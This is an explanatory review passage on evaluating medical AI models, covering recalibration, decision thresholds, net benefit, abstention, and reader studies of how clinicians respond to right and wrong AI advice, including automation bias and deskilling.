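Retraining also needs local patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and for rare diseases there are too few. A department that sees 10,000 people with chest pain a year would have about ten cases of aortic dissection. Eggleton and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model together by exchanging its parameters while each hospital keeps its own patient records. On chest X-rays, models trained this way did better at outside hospitals than models trained at a single site. Federated learning makes the training data more varied before release, when developers can still test the finished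 model at a new hospital.

When a hospital retrains a model, the result is a different model, so the external validation of the original no longer applies. The retrained model's score on that hospital's patients is an internal result. A vendor that retrains at every site and reports only the scores after retraining can show excellent results everywhere, even if none of its models would work at a new hospital without retraining.

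A hospital that does retrain the model should set aside later patients whose data were not used in retraining, and test three models on them: the original, the retrained version, and a simple model built on the same local data using only age, sex and blood results. If the simple model does as well as the retrained one, the purchase has added nothing. At the Brigham, that comparison would have favoured buying the X-ray model for dissection and rejecting it for heart attacks.

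## Calibration, thresholds and the balance of benefit and harm

A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still lead doctors there to scan or treat the wrong people. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, but a doctor has to decide whether one patient's risk is high enough to act on. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two models that estimate ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million people in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

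### A rarer disease

The frequency of the disease affects decisions just as much. The model in the first section's example, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, had a positive predictive value of 79% when 30% of patients were ill and 44% when 8% were. In a clinic where only 2% are ill, the value falls much further. For every 1,000 patients:

| | 30% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 270 | 18 |
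| Missed cases | 30 | 2 |
| False positives | 70 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 15.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 99.8% |

In the clinic there are more than five false alarms for every correct one. The negative predictive value has risen to 99.8%, but 98% of these patients are healthy anyway, so a negative result adds little information.

Even these clinic figures may be optimistic, because patients in an ordinary clinic often have earlier or milder disease than those in a test set, which may lower the model's sensitivity.

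### Choosing a threshold

Whether a positive predictive value of 15.5% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged patients. It means about five false alarms for each true case, which is acceptable if the next step is a blood test but probably far too many if it is major surgery.

To make this exact, let *B* be the benefit of acting on an ill patient instead of missing the disease, and *H* the harm of acting on a healthy one. If a patient's risk is *p*, acting brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The two are equal at the threshold probability:

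*p* / (1 − *p*) = *H* / *B*

If missing the disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold probability for scanning is 5%. Doctors rarely think in such ratios, but they can say how many people they would test to find one case. A doctor who would scan up to 50 people to find one aortic dissection is using a threshold of 2%.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses the choice of threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries judged thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, so even specialists considering the same decision can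 differ widely on where to set the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The benefit and harm are equal for someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

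Many studies instead choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. Fixing the sensitivity in advance, as Kolossváry's group did at 99%, leads to very different trade-offs depending on how common the disease is. At that sensitivity, the model in the first section's example raised about one false alarm per case when 30% of patients were ill, but it would raise about 20 per case if only 2% were ill.

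### Reading a calibration plot

A threshold of 5% is useful only if a predicted risk of 5% is accurate. A model is calibrated if, among patients whose risk it predicts to be 5%, about 5 in 100 have the disease, and the same holds for other predicted risks.

To check calibration, an evaluator sorts the test patients by predicted risk, splits them into perhaps ten equal groups, and plots the share of each group who were ill against the group's average predicted risk. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. They fall below it where the model overestimates risk and above it where the model underestimates risk. The plot should also show confidence intervals, since the groups are often small.

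Two numbers summarise the plot. They come from fitting a line to the log-odds, where the log-odds of a risk *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*):

log-odds of disease = *a* + *b* × log-odds predicted by the model

The calibration slope, *b*, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. This is typical of a model that has learnt random details of its training data. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1. It is ideally 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk overall.

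Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give an example from patients with stable chest pain. Researchers had built a model of obstructive coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients from 18 centres, and others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria. The calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04. This intercept means that the predicted odds were on average almost three times too high, so a prediction of 50% would correspond to a risk of roughly 26%. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the original centres (31%), which would normally make a model underestimate the risk, so the direction of the error became clear only through the local test.

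The suggested minimum for a precise calibration plot is 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it. If 2% of patients have the disease, finding 200 of them takes 10,000 records. The median test set in Feng's audit of multimodal studies had about 150 to 217 patients in total.

Papers on AI models often report calibration only as the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predictions. ECE is convenient for comparing models but does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate risk. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, a model that gave every patient a risk of 2% would have an ECE close to zero but could not distinguish patients who have the disease from those who do not.

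Adding a modality does not necessarily improve calibration. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to recognise 25 conditions in intensive care patients. Adding chest X-rays to the health records raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.739, but the expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

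They also report a much larger error, averaging 49 points, among patients who had the condition, and interpret it as severe miscalibration. I doubt that it is, because every patient in that group is ill, so the observed frequency is 100% by definition. If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a risk of 7%, the model is calibrated, yet its error by this measure would be 93 points. The 49 points therefore mostly reflect how poorly the model separates ill patients from healthy ones.

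### Recalibration

A change in disease frequency between sites is a common reason for poor calibration. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that such a change can make a model's calibration, decision threshold and reported scores unreliable. It recommends estimating the frequency at the new site first, then recalibrating the model and resetting the threshold.

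If only the frequency has changed, the correction is simple. The odds of disease are 3 to 7 when 30% of patients are ill and 1 to 49 when 2% are, which is 21 times lower. Dividing each patient's predicted odds by 21 corrects the risk:

| Predicted risk (model built at 30%) | Actual risk in the clinic (2%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 30% |

Without the correction, a clinic with a threshold of 5% would scan people whose risk is 1 in 400.

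The Innsbruck result shows that other things often change too. When they do, an evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* from local patients and use the fitted line to convert each prediction, a method known as logistic recalibration or Platt scaling. With few local patients, it is safer to adjust only the intercept. The evaluator should check the result on patients whose data were not used in the fitting.

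Recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged and can make a model look worse on familiar measures. When Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Recalibrating it made the probabilities more accurate but lowered the share of women it classified correctly at the 10% threshold. The recalibrated risks were higher, so more women crossed the threshold, and the model missed fewer cancers but gave more false alarms. Accuracy counts these errors equally, even though choosing a 10% threshold means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

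### Confidence from vision-language models

A vision-language model's stated confidence is generated text and should not be treated as a probability until it has been tested as one. It also applies to the model's answer, not to the disease, so 90% confidence in "no dissection" would mean a 10% risk of dissection, far above any sensible threshold for ordering a scan.

Models' stated confidence has mostly done poorly in tests. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, asked three inexpensive commercial models to rate their confidence from one to five on 318 cases. At the highest rating, Gemini 3 Flash's diagnosis matched at least one of three dermatologists 67% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini's 47%. Dermatologists often disagree with each other about such photographs, so some of the mismatches may not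 be errors. More seriously, the rating for the leading diagnosis barely varied. It averaged just over four for every model and had almost no relation to how sure the dermatologists were.

A more accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an audit of six models on brain MRI, the most accurate model was also the most confident when wrong, at 97% on average. Calibration can also differ widely between commercial models. On chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) measured an expected calibration error of 0.41 for GPT-5.1 and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash.

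Recalibration also helped when Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested open models on questions about medical images in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. For mid-sized models answering open-ended questions, Platt scaling cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence from 0.42 to 0.04. Changing the prompt helped much less, and larger models were no better calibrated than small ones.

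But scaling did not make the confidence figures better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One model, InternVL3-8B, stated higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one in only 61% of pairs, both before and after scaling. Adding a measure of how much the answer changed when the researchers altered the image raised this to 74%. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, instead retrained two models to state better confidence figures, which reduced the calibration error by at least 60% and improved the separation of right from wrong answers. Both approaches require cases with known answers, and a hospital should include some of its own.

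### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the true positives, the false positives and the threshold in one number. Each true positive is worth *B* and each false positive costs *H*, so for *n* patients the total is TP × *B* − FP × *H*. Dividing by *n* and by *B* expresses the result in true positives per patient. Since *H* / *B* equals *p* / (1 − *p*) at the threshold:

net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

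For the clinic with 18 true positives and 98 false positives per 1,000 patients, a threshold of 5% gives 0.018 − 0.098 × 0.0526, or about 0.013. This is as good as finding 13 ill patients per 1,000 without a single false alarm. The figure means little until one compares it with acting on everyone and acting on no one:

| Strategy | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the patients the model flags | 0.013 | −0.0065 |
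| Act on everyone | −0.032 | −0.225 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, using the model is the best choice. At 20%, it is worse than doing nothing, because a flagged patient has a 15.5% chance of being ill and the doctor wants at least 20% before acting. Patients the model clears have a risk of 2 in 884, or about 0.2%, so the model is useful at any threshold between 0.2% and 15.5%.

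This example assumes a fixed alarm. If the model outputs a probability, the evaluator moves the cut-off to match each threshold and plots the net benefit across a range as a decision curve. Calibration directly affects net benefit. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated the risk of cancer and so had a lower net benefit than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy.

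A large net benefit can also be misleading when the disease is common. ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold, but 49% of the women had cancer, and performing advanced surgery on every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers. This is a real gain, but its size cannot be judged from the 0.44 alone.

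The evaluator should set the range of reasonable thresholds before looking at the decision curve. A common mistake is to see that a model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40% and then advise doctors to act at 30%. If the model beats the alternatives in only part of the reasonable range, its benefit is unproven for anyone whose threshold falls outside that part.

Vickers and colleagues consider confidence intervals secondary because a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. I would still calculate one for a rare disease. With only 20 ill patients among the 1,000, the interval around 0.013 runs from about 0.005 to 0.021, which is a good reason to collect more data.

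A multimodal model may also need an extra test, and net benefit can account for its burden. Suppose a doctor would give the test to at most 200 people to find one case, even if the test were perfect. The evaluator subtracts 1/200, or 0.005, from the model's net benefit. In the example, net benefit would drop from 0.013 to 0.008, and a simpler model without the test might have a higher one. Only about a fifth of the studies in Feng's audit assessed this balance of benefit and harm.

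### Letting the model pass on uncertain cases

A model can abstain on uncertain cases and leave them to a clinician. A report on such a model should always give both its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), because either is easy to improve by worsening the other.

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested whether stated confidence could decide which cases to pass on. Eight open models looked for tumours or other gross abnormalities in brain MRI slices, 1,206 of them from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. The researchers tried every possible confidence cut-off, and none kept any model's selective risk, the error rate among the slices it answered, to 5% or less. At a limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices and the other models 2.5% at most. The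 researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the answers, so results would probably be worse on new patients. Some answers may have been wrongly counted as errors, because the correct labels came from outlines drawn on several types of scan and a lesion may not be visible on the single slice a model received.

The main problem was that a model's confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was right. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 97% for both correct and false reports of a tumour. For two models, accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence covered more slices within a 20% error limit than any confidence cut-off did. But the error rate of such a rule depends heavily on how common disease is. In the original mix, where 70% of slices were abnormal, 17% of Gemma's "tumour" answers were wrong. If 10% of slices were abnormal, 81% of its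 "tumour" answers would be wrong.

An error limit can also be too easy to meet. In the clinic where 2% of patients are ill, a program that declares everyone healthy answers every case with a selective risk of only 2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came close to doing this in the MRI study, where it met a 20% error limit on healthy volunteers without abstaining but found only 4% of the abnormal slices in the glioma patients. Evaluators should therefore report missed cases and false alarms separately.

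Many systems treat a probability near 50% as the most uncertain. For a rare disease, the patients closest to 50% are usually those with the highest risk, so the model abstains on them first. This probably helps explain why abstention lowered the average AUROC in the intensive care study by Lechuga López and colleagues. When the threshold for ordering a scan is a 5% risk, the uncertain patients are those with a risk near 5%.

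A complete report also follows the patients whom the model passes on. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are ill and the results are these:

| | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Model clears | 700 | 1 |
| Model flags | 50 | 12 |
| Model passes on | 250 | 7 |

The coverage is 75% and the selective risk is 5.2% (one missed case and 38 false alarms among 750 answers). The model gave an answer for 13 of the ill patients and found 12 of them, a sensitivity of 92%. If clinicians recognise five of the seven ill patients for whom the model gave no answer, the hospital finds 17 of 20, or 85%. The 85% is the figure to compare with the hospital's sensitivity without the model.

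When a model is uncertain, it is sometimes better to get more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking for more data about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. For the woman with chest pain, a model might reasonably ask for a second troponin test, but it should refer her to a doctor immediately for the suspected dissection.

### What past data cannot show

A net benefit calculated from old records assumes doctors order a scan for every patient the model flags and for nobody else. In practice, doctors may ignore an alarm that is wrong five times out of six, or order a scan for a patient the model did not flag. The calculation also assumes a scanner is available and the result arrives in time.

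Simulations of abstention usually make a similar assumption, that clinicians will treat the cases passed to them as they would if there were no model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, using descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Their model estimated the probability of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from each patient's X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. Some clinicians saw all its predictions. For others, the software hid the wrong ones and displayed "the model defers to you".

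For the conditions the model got wrong, clinicians working without it failed to treat 31% of the patients who needed treatment. When the software showed that the model had deferred, they failed to treat 42%, about the same as when they saw the wrong prediction (41%). Deferring did prevent the extra unnecessary treatment that the wrong predictions had caused. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

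This was an online survey, and the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would probably hide some correct ones and show some incorrect ones.

Using a model can also change the outcomes later used to evaluate it. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive, and doctors therefore withhold intensive treatment. If the patient dies, the prediction counts as correct, although treatment might have prevented the death. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) argue that, because of such self-fulfilling prophecies, a model can have good discrimination and calibration after deployment and still harm patients.

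## Testing the model with clinicians

When a doctor makes the final diagnosis, patients depend on how accurate the doctor is when using the model. That accuracy can differ widely from the model's own because doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Researchers measure both effects in a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose cases with and without the model.

Suppose clinicians diagnose 1,000 cases alone, and then with advice from a model that is right on 900 of them:

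| | Cases | Correct alone | Correct with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 740 | 855 | +115 |
| Model wrong | 100 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 895 | +95 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%, a net gain of 95 cases. Reporting only this gain would hide the 20 correct diagnoses lost among the 100 cases where the model was wrong.

In this example, advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 20 points when it is wrong. If *a* is the share of cases the model gets right, and clinicians keep reacting in the same way:

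change in accuracy = 12.8 × *a* − 20 × (1 − *a*)

The change reaches zero when the model is right in 61% of cases, so a model that loses enough accuracy at a new hospital can start to do harm even if the doctors there behave exactly as the first group did. The formula also counts every case equally, but few hospitals would want to use the model if the 20 lost diagnoses were aortic dissections and the 115 gained were strained muscles.

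### Helped and harmed cases in a voice clinic

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the same table with real results. The model uses voice recordings, measurements of the sound and basic patient information to suggest one of seven categories for a patient's voice problem before anyone looks at the larynx with a camera. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat clinicians first judged 25 patients each without the model. One to two weeks later, they saw the same patients again with their own earlier answers and the model's suggestions, and could change their answers.

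| | Assessments | Correct before | Newly correct | Newly wrong | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 536 | 296 | 94 | 15 | 375 |
| Model wrong | 264 | 102 | 5 | 28 | 79 |
| All | 800 | 398 | 99 | 43 | 454 |

Clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% when they used the model, although the model alone was right for 71% of the patients. Their accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points when the model was right and fell by 8.7 points when the model was wrong.

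Clinicians dropped 15 correct answers (5%) even though the model agreed with them, which gives a baseline for how often people abandon a correct answer for reasons other than bad advice. When the model disagreed with a correct answer, clinicians dropped it 27% of the time. They were also poor at telling good advice from bad. When their first answer differed from the model's, they switched to the model's in 39% of cases if it was right and in 30% if it was wrong.

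Every clinician worked alone first and then with the model, so some of the 99 corrections may have come from looking at the patient again. Hou and colleagues call for a randomised study in which a control group takes a second look without the model.

### How to design a reader study

In a crossover study, each clinician diagnoses the same cases with and without the model, and researchers randomise which comes first. This compares clinicians with themselves, so differences in skill between them matter less. Because clinicians may remember the cases, researchers leave a washout period, usually of several weeks, between the two readings. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left four weeks when they tested a model that uses only images of lung tissue slides. Eight pathologists assessed 658 cases, and their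 accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it.

In a parallel study, researchers randomly assign each clinician to work either with the model or without it. No clinician sees a case twice, so memory is not a problem, but one group may happen to contain better clinicians, so this design needs more participants. In both designs the clinicians know whether they have the model's help, so the people who grade their answers should not know.

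A study needs many clinicians as well as many cases, because answers from the same person resemble each other. University Hospital, Lille's *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial (REFINe)*, a registry entry, gives the assumption behind one trial's sample size, which is a correlation of 0.10 between one participant's answers. For estimating the average accuracy of doctors in general, *n* answers from people who each diagnose *m* cases are then worth about:

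*n* / (1 + 0.10 × (*m* − 1)) independent answers

Correlated answers from the same clinician provide less information than independent ones. If the correlation is 0.1, 1,000 answers from 100 clinicians who each diagnose ten cases provide about as much information as 526 independent answers. If two clinicians each diagnose 500 cases, their 1,000 answers provide only about as much as 20. Cases also differ in difficulty, so the analysis has to account for variation between clinicians and between cases.

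Good models make few mistakes, so an ordinary reader study gives little evidence about how clinicians respond to bad advice. In Guo and colleagues' study, pathologists saw a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and lost 12 correct answers in those readings. Some researchers therefore insert wrong advice on purpose. This measures how clinicians react to an error but not how often they will meet one, so an evaluator has to combine the result with the model's real error rate. In the invented example, a loss of 20 points on a tenth of the cases is a loss of two points overall.

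### Four randomised studies

Four randomised studies published in 2026 tested language models as diagnostic assistants. They provide little evidence about reading images, because in three of them the model received only text.

| Cases | Who diagnosed them | What the model received | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 97 participants, mostly specialists | Complex written cases | 37.2% | 57.5% |
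| Rheumatic disease | 68 medical students | Text that the students entered | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| Simulated primary care | 13 family doctors | The live conversation | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Complex heart disease | 9 general cardiologists | Written test reports | Preferred in 32.7% of cases | Preferred in 46.7% of cases |

The kidney and primary care studies counted an answer as correct if any of up to three diagnoses was right. The student figures are for the top diagnosis only. In the heart study, specialists compared two assessments of each patient and could rate them as equal.

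*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a parallel trial on diagnosing kidney disease, with 556 case evaluations. Participants in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise once. Bentegeac and colleagues call the cases multimodal, but they do not specify in the main article whether GPT-5 received images or written descriptions of them.

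GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, about 20 percentage points more than the doctors it was helping. In 178 evaluations, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the doctors corrected their answers in only 85 of these.

Before seeing the AI's suggestions, the AI group scored 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the control group. The groups may have differed by chance, or participants in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew they would get suggestions. The AI group's 32-point rise therefore overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups' final scores is a fairer estimate.

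Only one of the participants' 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. But GPT-5 was wrong too rarely for all 69 to have involved bad advice, so the evidence that participants resist its errors comes from far fewer cases.

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave each student three written teaching cases. The control group could use search engines and reference sites, and the other group could also use ChatGPT-4o. Students who had ChatGPT-4o did better than the model alone, which scored 71.6%. This result is unusual, but the cases were typical examples from a public website, and supervisors made sure that students entered each case in full.

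Despite the average result, ChatGPT made students less accurate in one case. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Of the 34 students in the AI group, 25 had the right diagnosis before using ChatGPT and 18 had it afterwards. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

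*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study in which 13 doctors held 260 spoken consultations with an AI system that played the patient. The copilot listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The researchers randomised the cases, and every doctor worked both with and without the copilot. Consultations took about 11% longer with it.

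The copilot and the simulated patient both ran on versions of GPT-4o, which may have helped the copilot if the patient described symptoms in a way that such models handle well. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot. The gain in the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, from 47.8% to 57.0%, could be due to chance.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 consecutive patients seen at a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with AMIE, a Google system. AMIE received written reports of ECGs, ultrasound scans, MRI scans and exercise tests, while the cardiologists could also open the original images and recordings.

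Specialists who did not know which assessments had been made with AMIE's help found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They found important omissions in 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The assisted assessments had better plans for treatment and further tests, but the two groups were equivalent on diagnosis, so this trial does not show that AMIE makes cardiologists better at diagnosis.

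The cardiologists reported that AMIE made up information that was probably significant in 6.5% of cases. In one of its mistakes, AMIE had no test dates and concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of a patient's heart function must be wrong. Both were correct, and they differed because the patient had received treatment between the tests.

### Why the results differ

How well a model compares with clinicians depends heavily on what the clinicians could look up. The kidney and primary care studies allowed the comparison group no outside help, which makes the model look better, as it did in Microsoft's first comparison with doctors. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians with their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than both groups, so in that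 trial most of the model's advantage did not carry over to the physicians who used it.

In the simulated consultations, the copilot raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases, where there was more room for improvement, and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast because Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how badly the unassisted doctors had done. If those doctors were merely unlucky on a case, it counted as hard, and the copilot then seemed to help.

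Less experienced clinicians might gain more. In Hou and colleagues' study, trainees gained 13 points and chief physicians 3, but each group had only six people, and the kidney trial found no clear difference by experience. Neither study was large enough to settle the question.

How the advice is presented also matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested AI as a first opinion, which doctors read before forming a view, and as a second opinion, which they read afterwards. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85% with the AI as first opinion and 82% with it as second, compared with 75% with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone.

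Doctors can also give AI advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they discounted its output. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team ran the experiment, proposes showing the model's advice only when the clinician is unsure.

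### Explanations that mislead

An explanation ought to help a doctor to spot a wrong suggestion. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4 received both the text and the images, so this randomised study comes closer to multimodal diagnosis than the four above. Some radiologists worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

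| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as the first entry in a list of possible diagnoses, even though such a list resembles good medical practice. The step-by-step format did best partly because it made GPT-4 more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The result therefore does not establish that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

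Citations have a similar weakness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians a language model's answers to written dermatology questions, along with the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

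When the model was wrong, physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer if they thought a source supported the model. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. A genuine source can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

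*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour's group in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations that highlighted parts of the image did not remove the effect.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Counting how often doctors agree with the model's errors overstates this bias, because doctors and models find many of the same cases difficult. In the simulated consultations, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion from the copilot gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), while doctors who could not see the suggestion gave it in 19 of 47 (40%). Only the difference between these rates can be automation bias, and with so few cases it could be due to chance.

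Experiments with planted errors give clearer results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

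So experience reduced the effect without removing it. The size of the fall may not apply to everyday practice, because the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then an error rate of 30%. Clinicians would probably learn to distrust a model that was wrong so often. Rare mistakes by an accurate model might mislead them more, but 50 mammograms are too few to test that.

Training does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from wrong AI advice. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o, to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that those who received advice with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who received correct advice. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model.

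Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial by Qazi's group, in which physicians who had taken an AI course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Trained doctors can therefore improve a great deal with a model's help and still follow its bad advice.

For the woman with chest pain, the dangerous error would be for the model to report confidently that her clear X-ray and normal troponin rule out dissection. A doctor who already suspected a strained muscle would have little reason to question it. A reader study for such a model should include several cases like this, in which wrong advice supports the harmless diagnosis.

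### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a model for months may become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain the fall.

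A later prospective trial did not confirm this loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The less experienced doctors' detection rate for the polyps counted in the trial was 31.9% before they used the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% in unassisted examinations afterwards. The difference between 31.9% and 36.3% could be due to chance, so the trial found neither a clear loss of skill nor lasting learning. The experienced doctors did not improve significantly with the software, and the trial found no decline in their unassisted work.

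Both studies concern one visual task, so their findings may not apply to multimodal models, which also take over some of the weighing of evidence. A hospital can check whether its doctors' own diagnostic skill declines by having them diagnose a set of cases unaided before the model arrives and a comparable set, also unaided, some months later. Without the first test, it can't detect a decline.

### Whether assistance still helps on balance

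In every study above that counted both, clinicians changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so these failures do not mean that doctors should work without AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies of AI-assisted reading of cancer images. With assistance, sensitivity rose from 0.66 to 0.79 and specificity from 0.82 to 0.87, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

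*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance. However, clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

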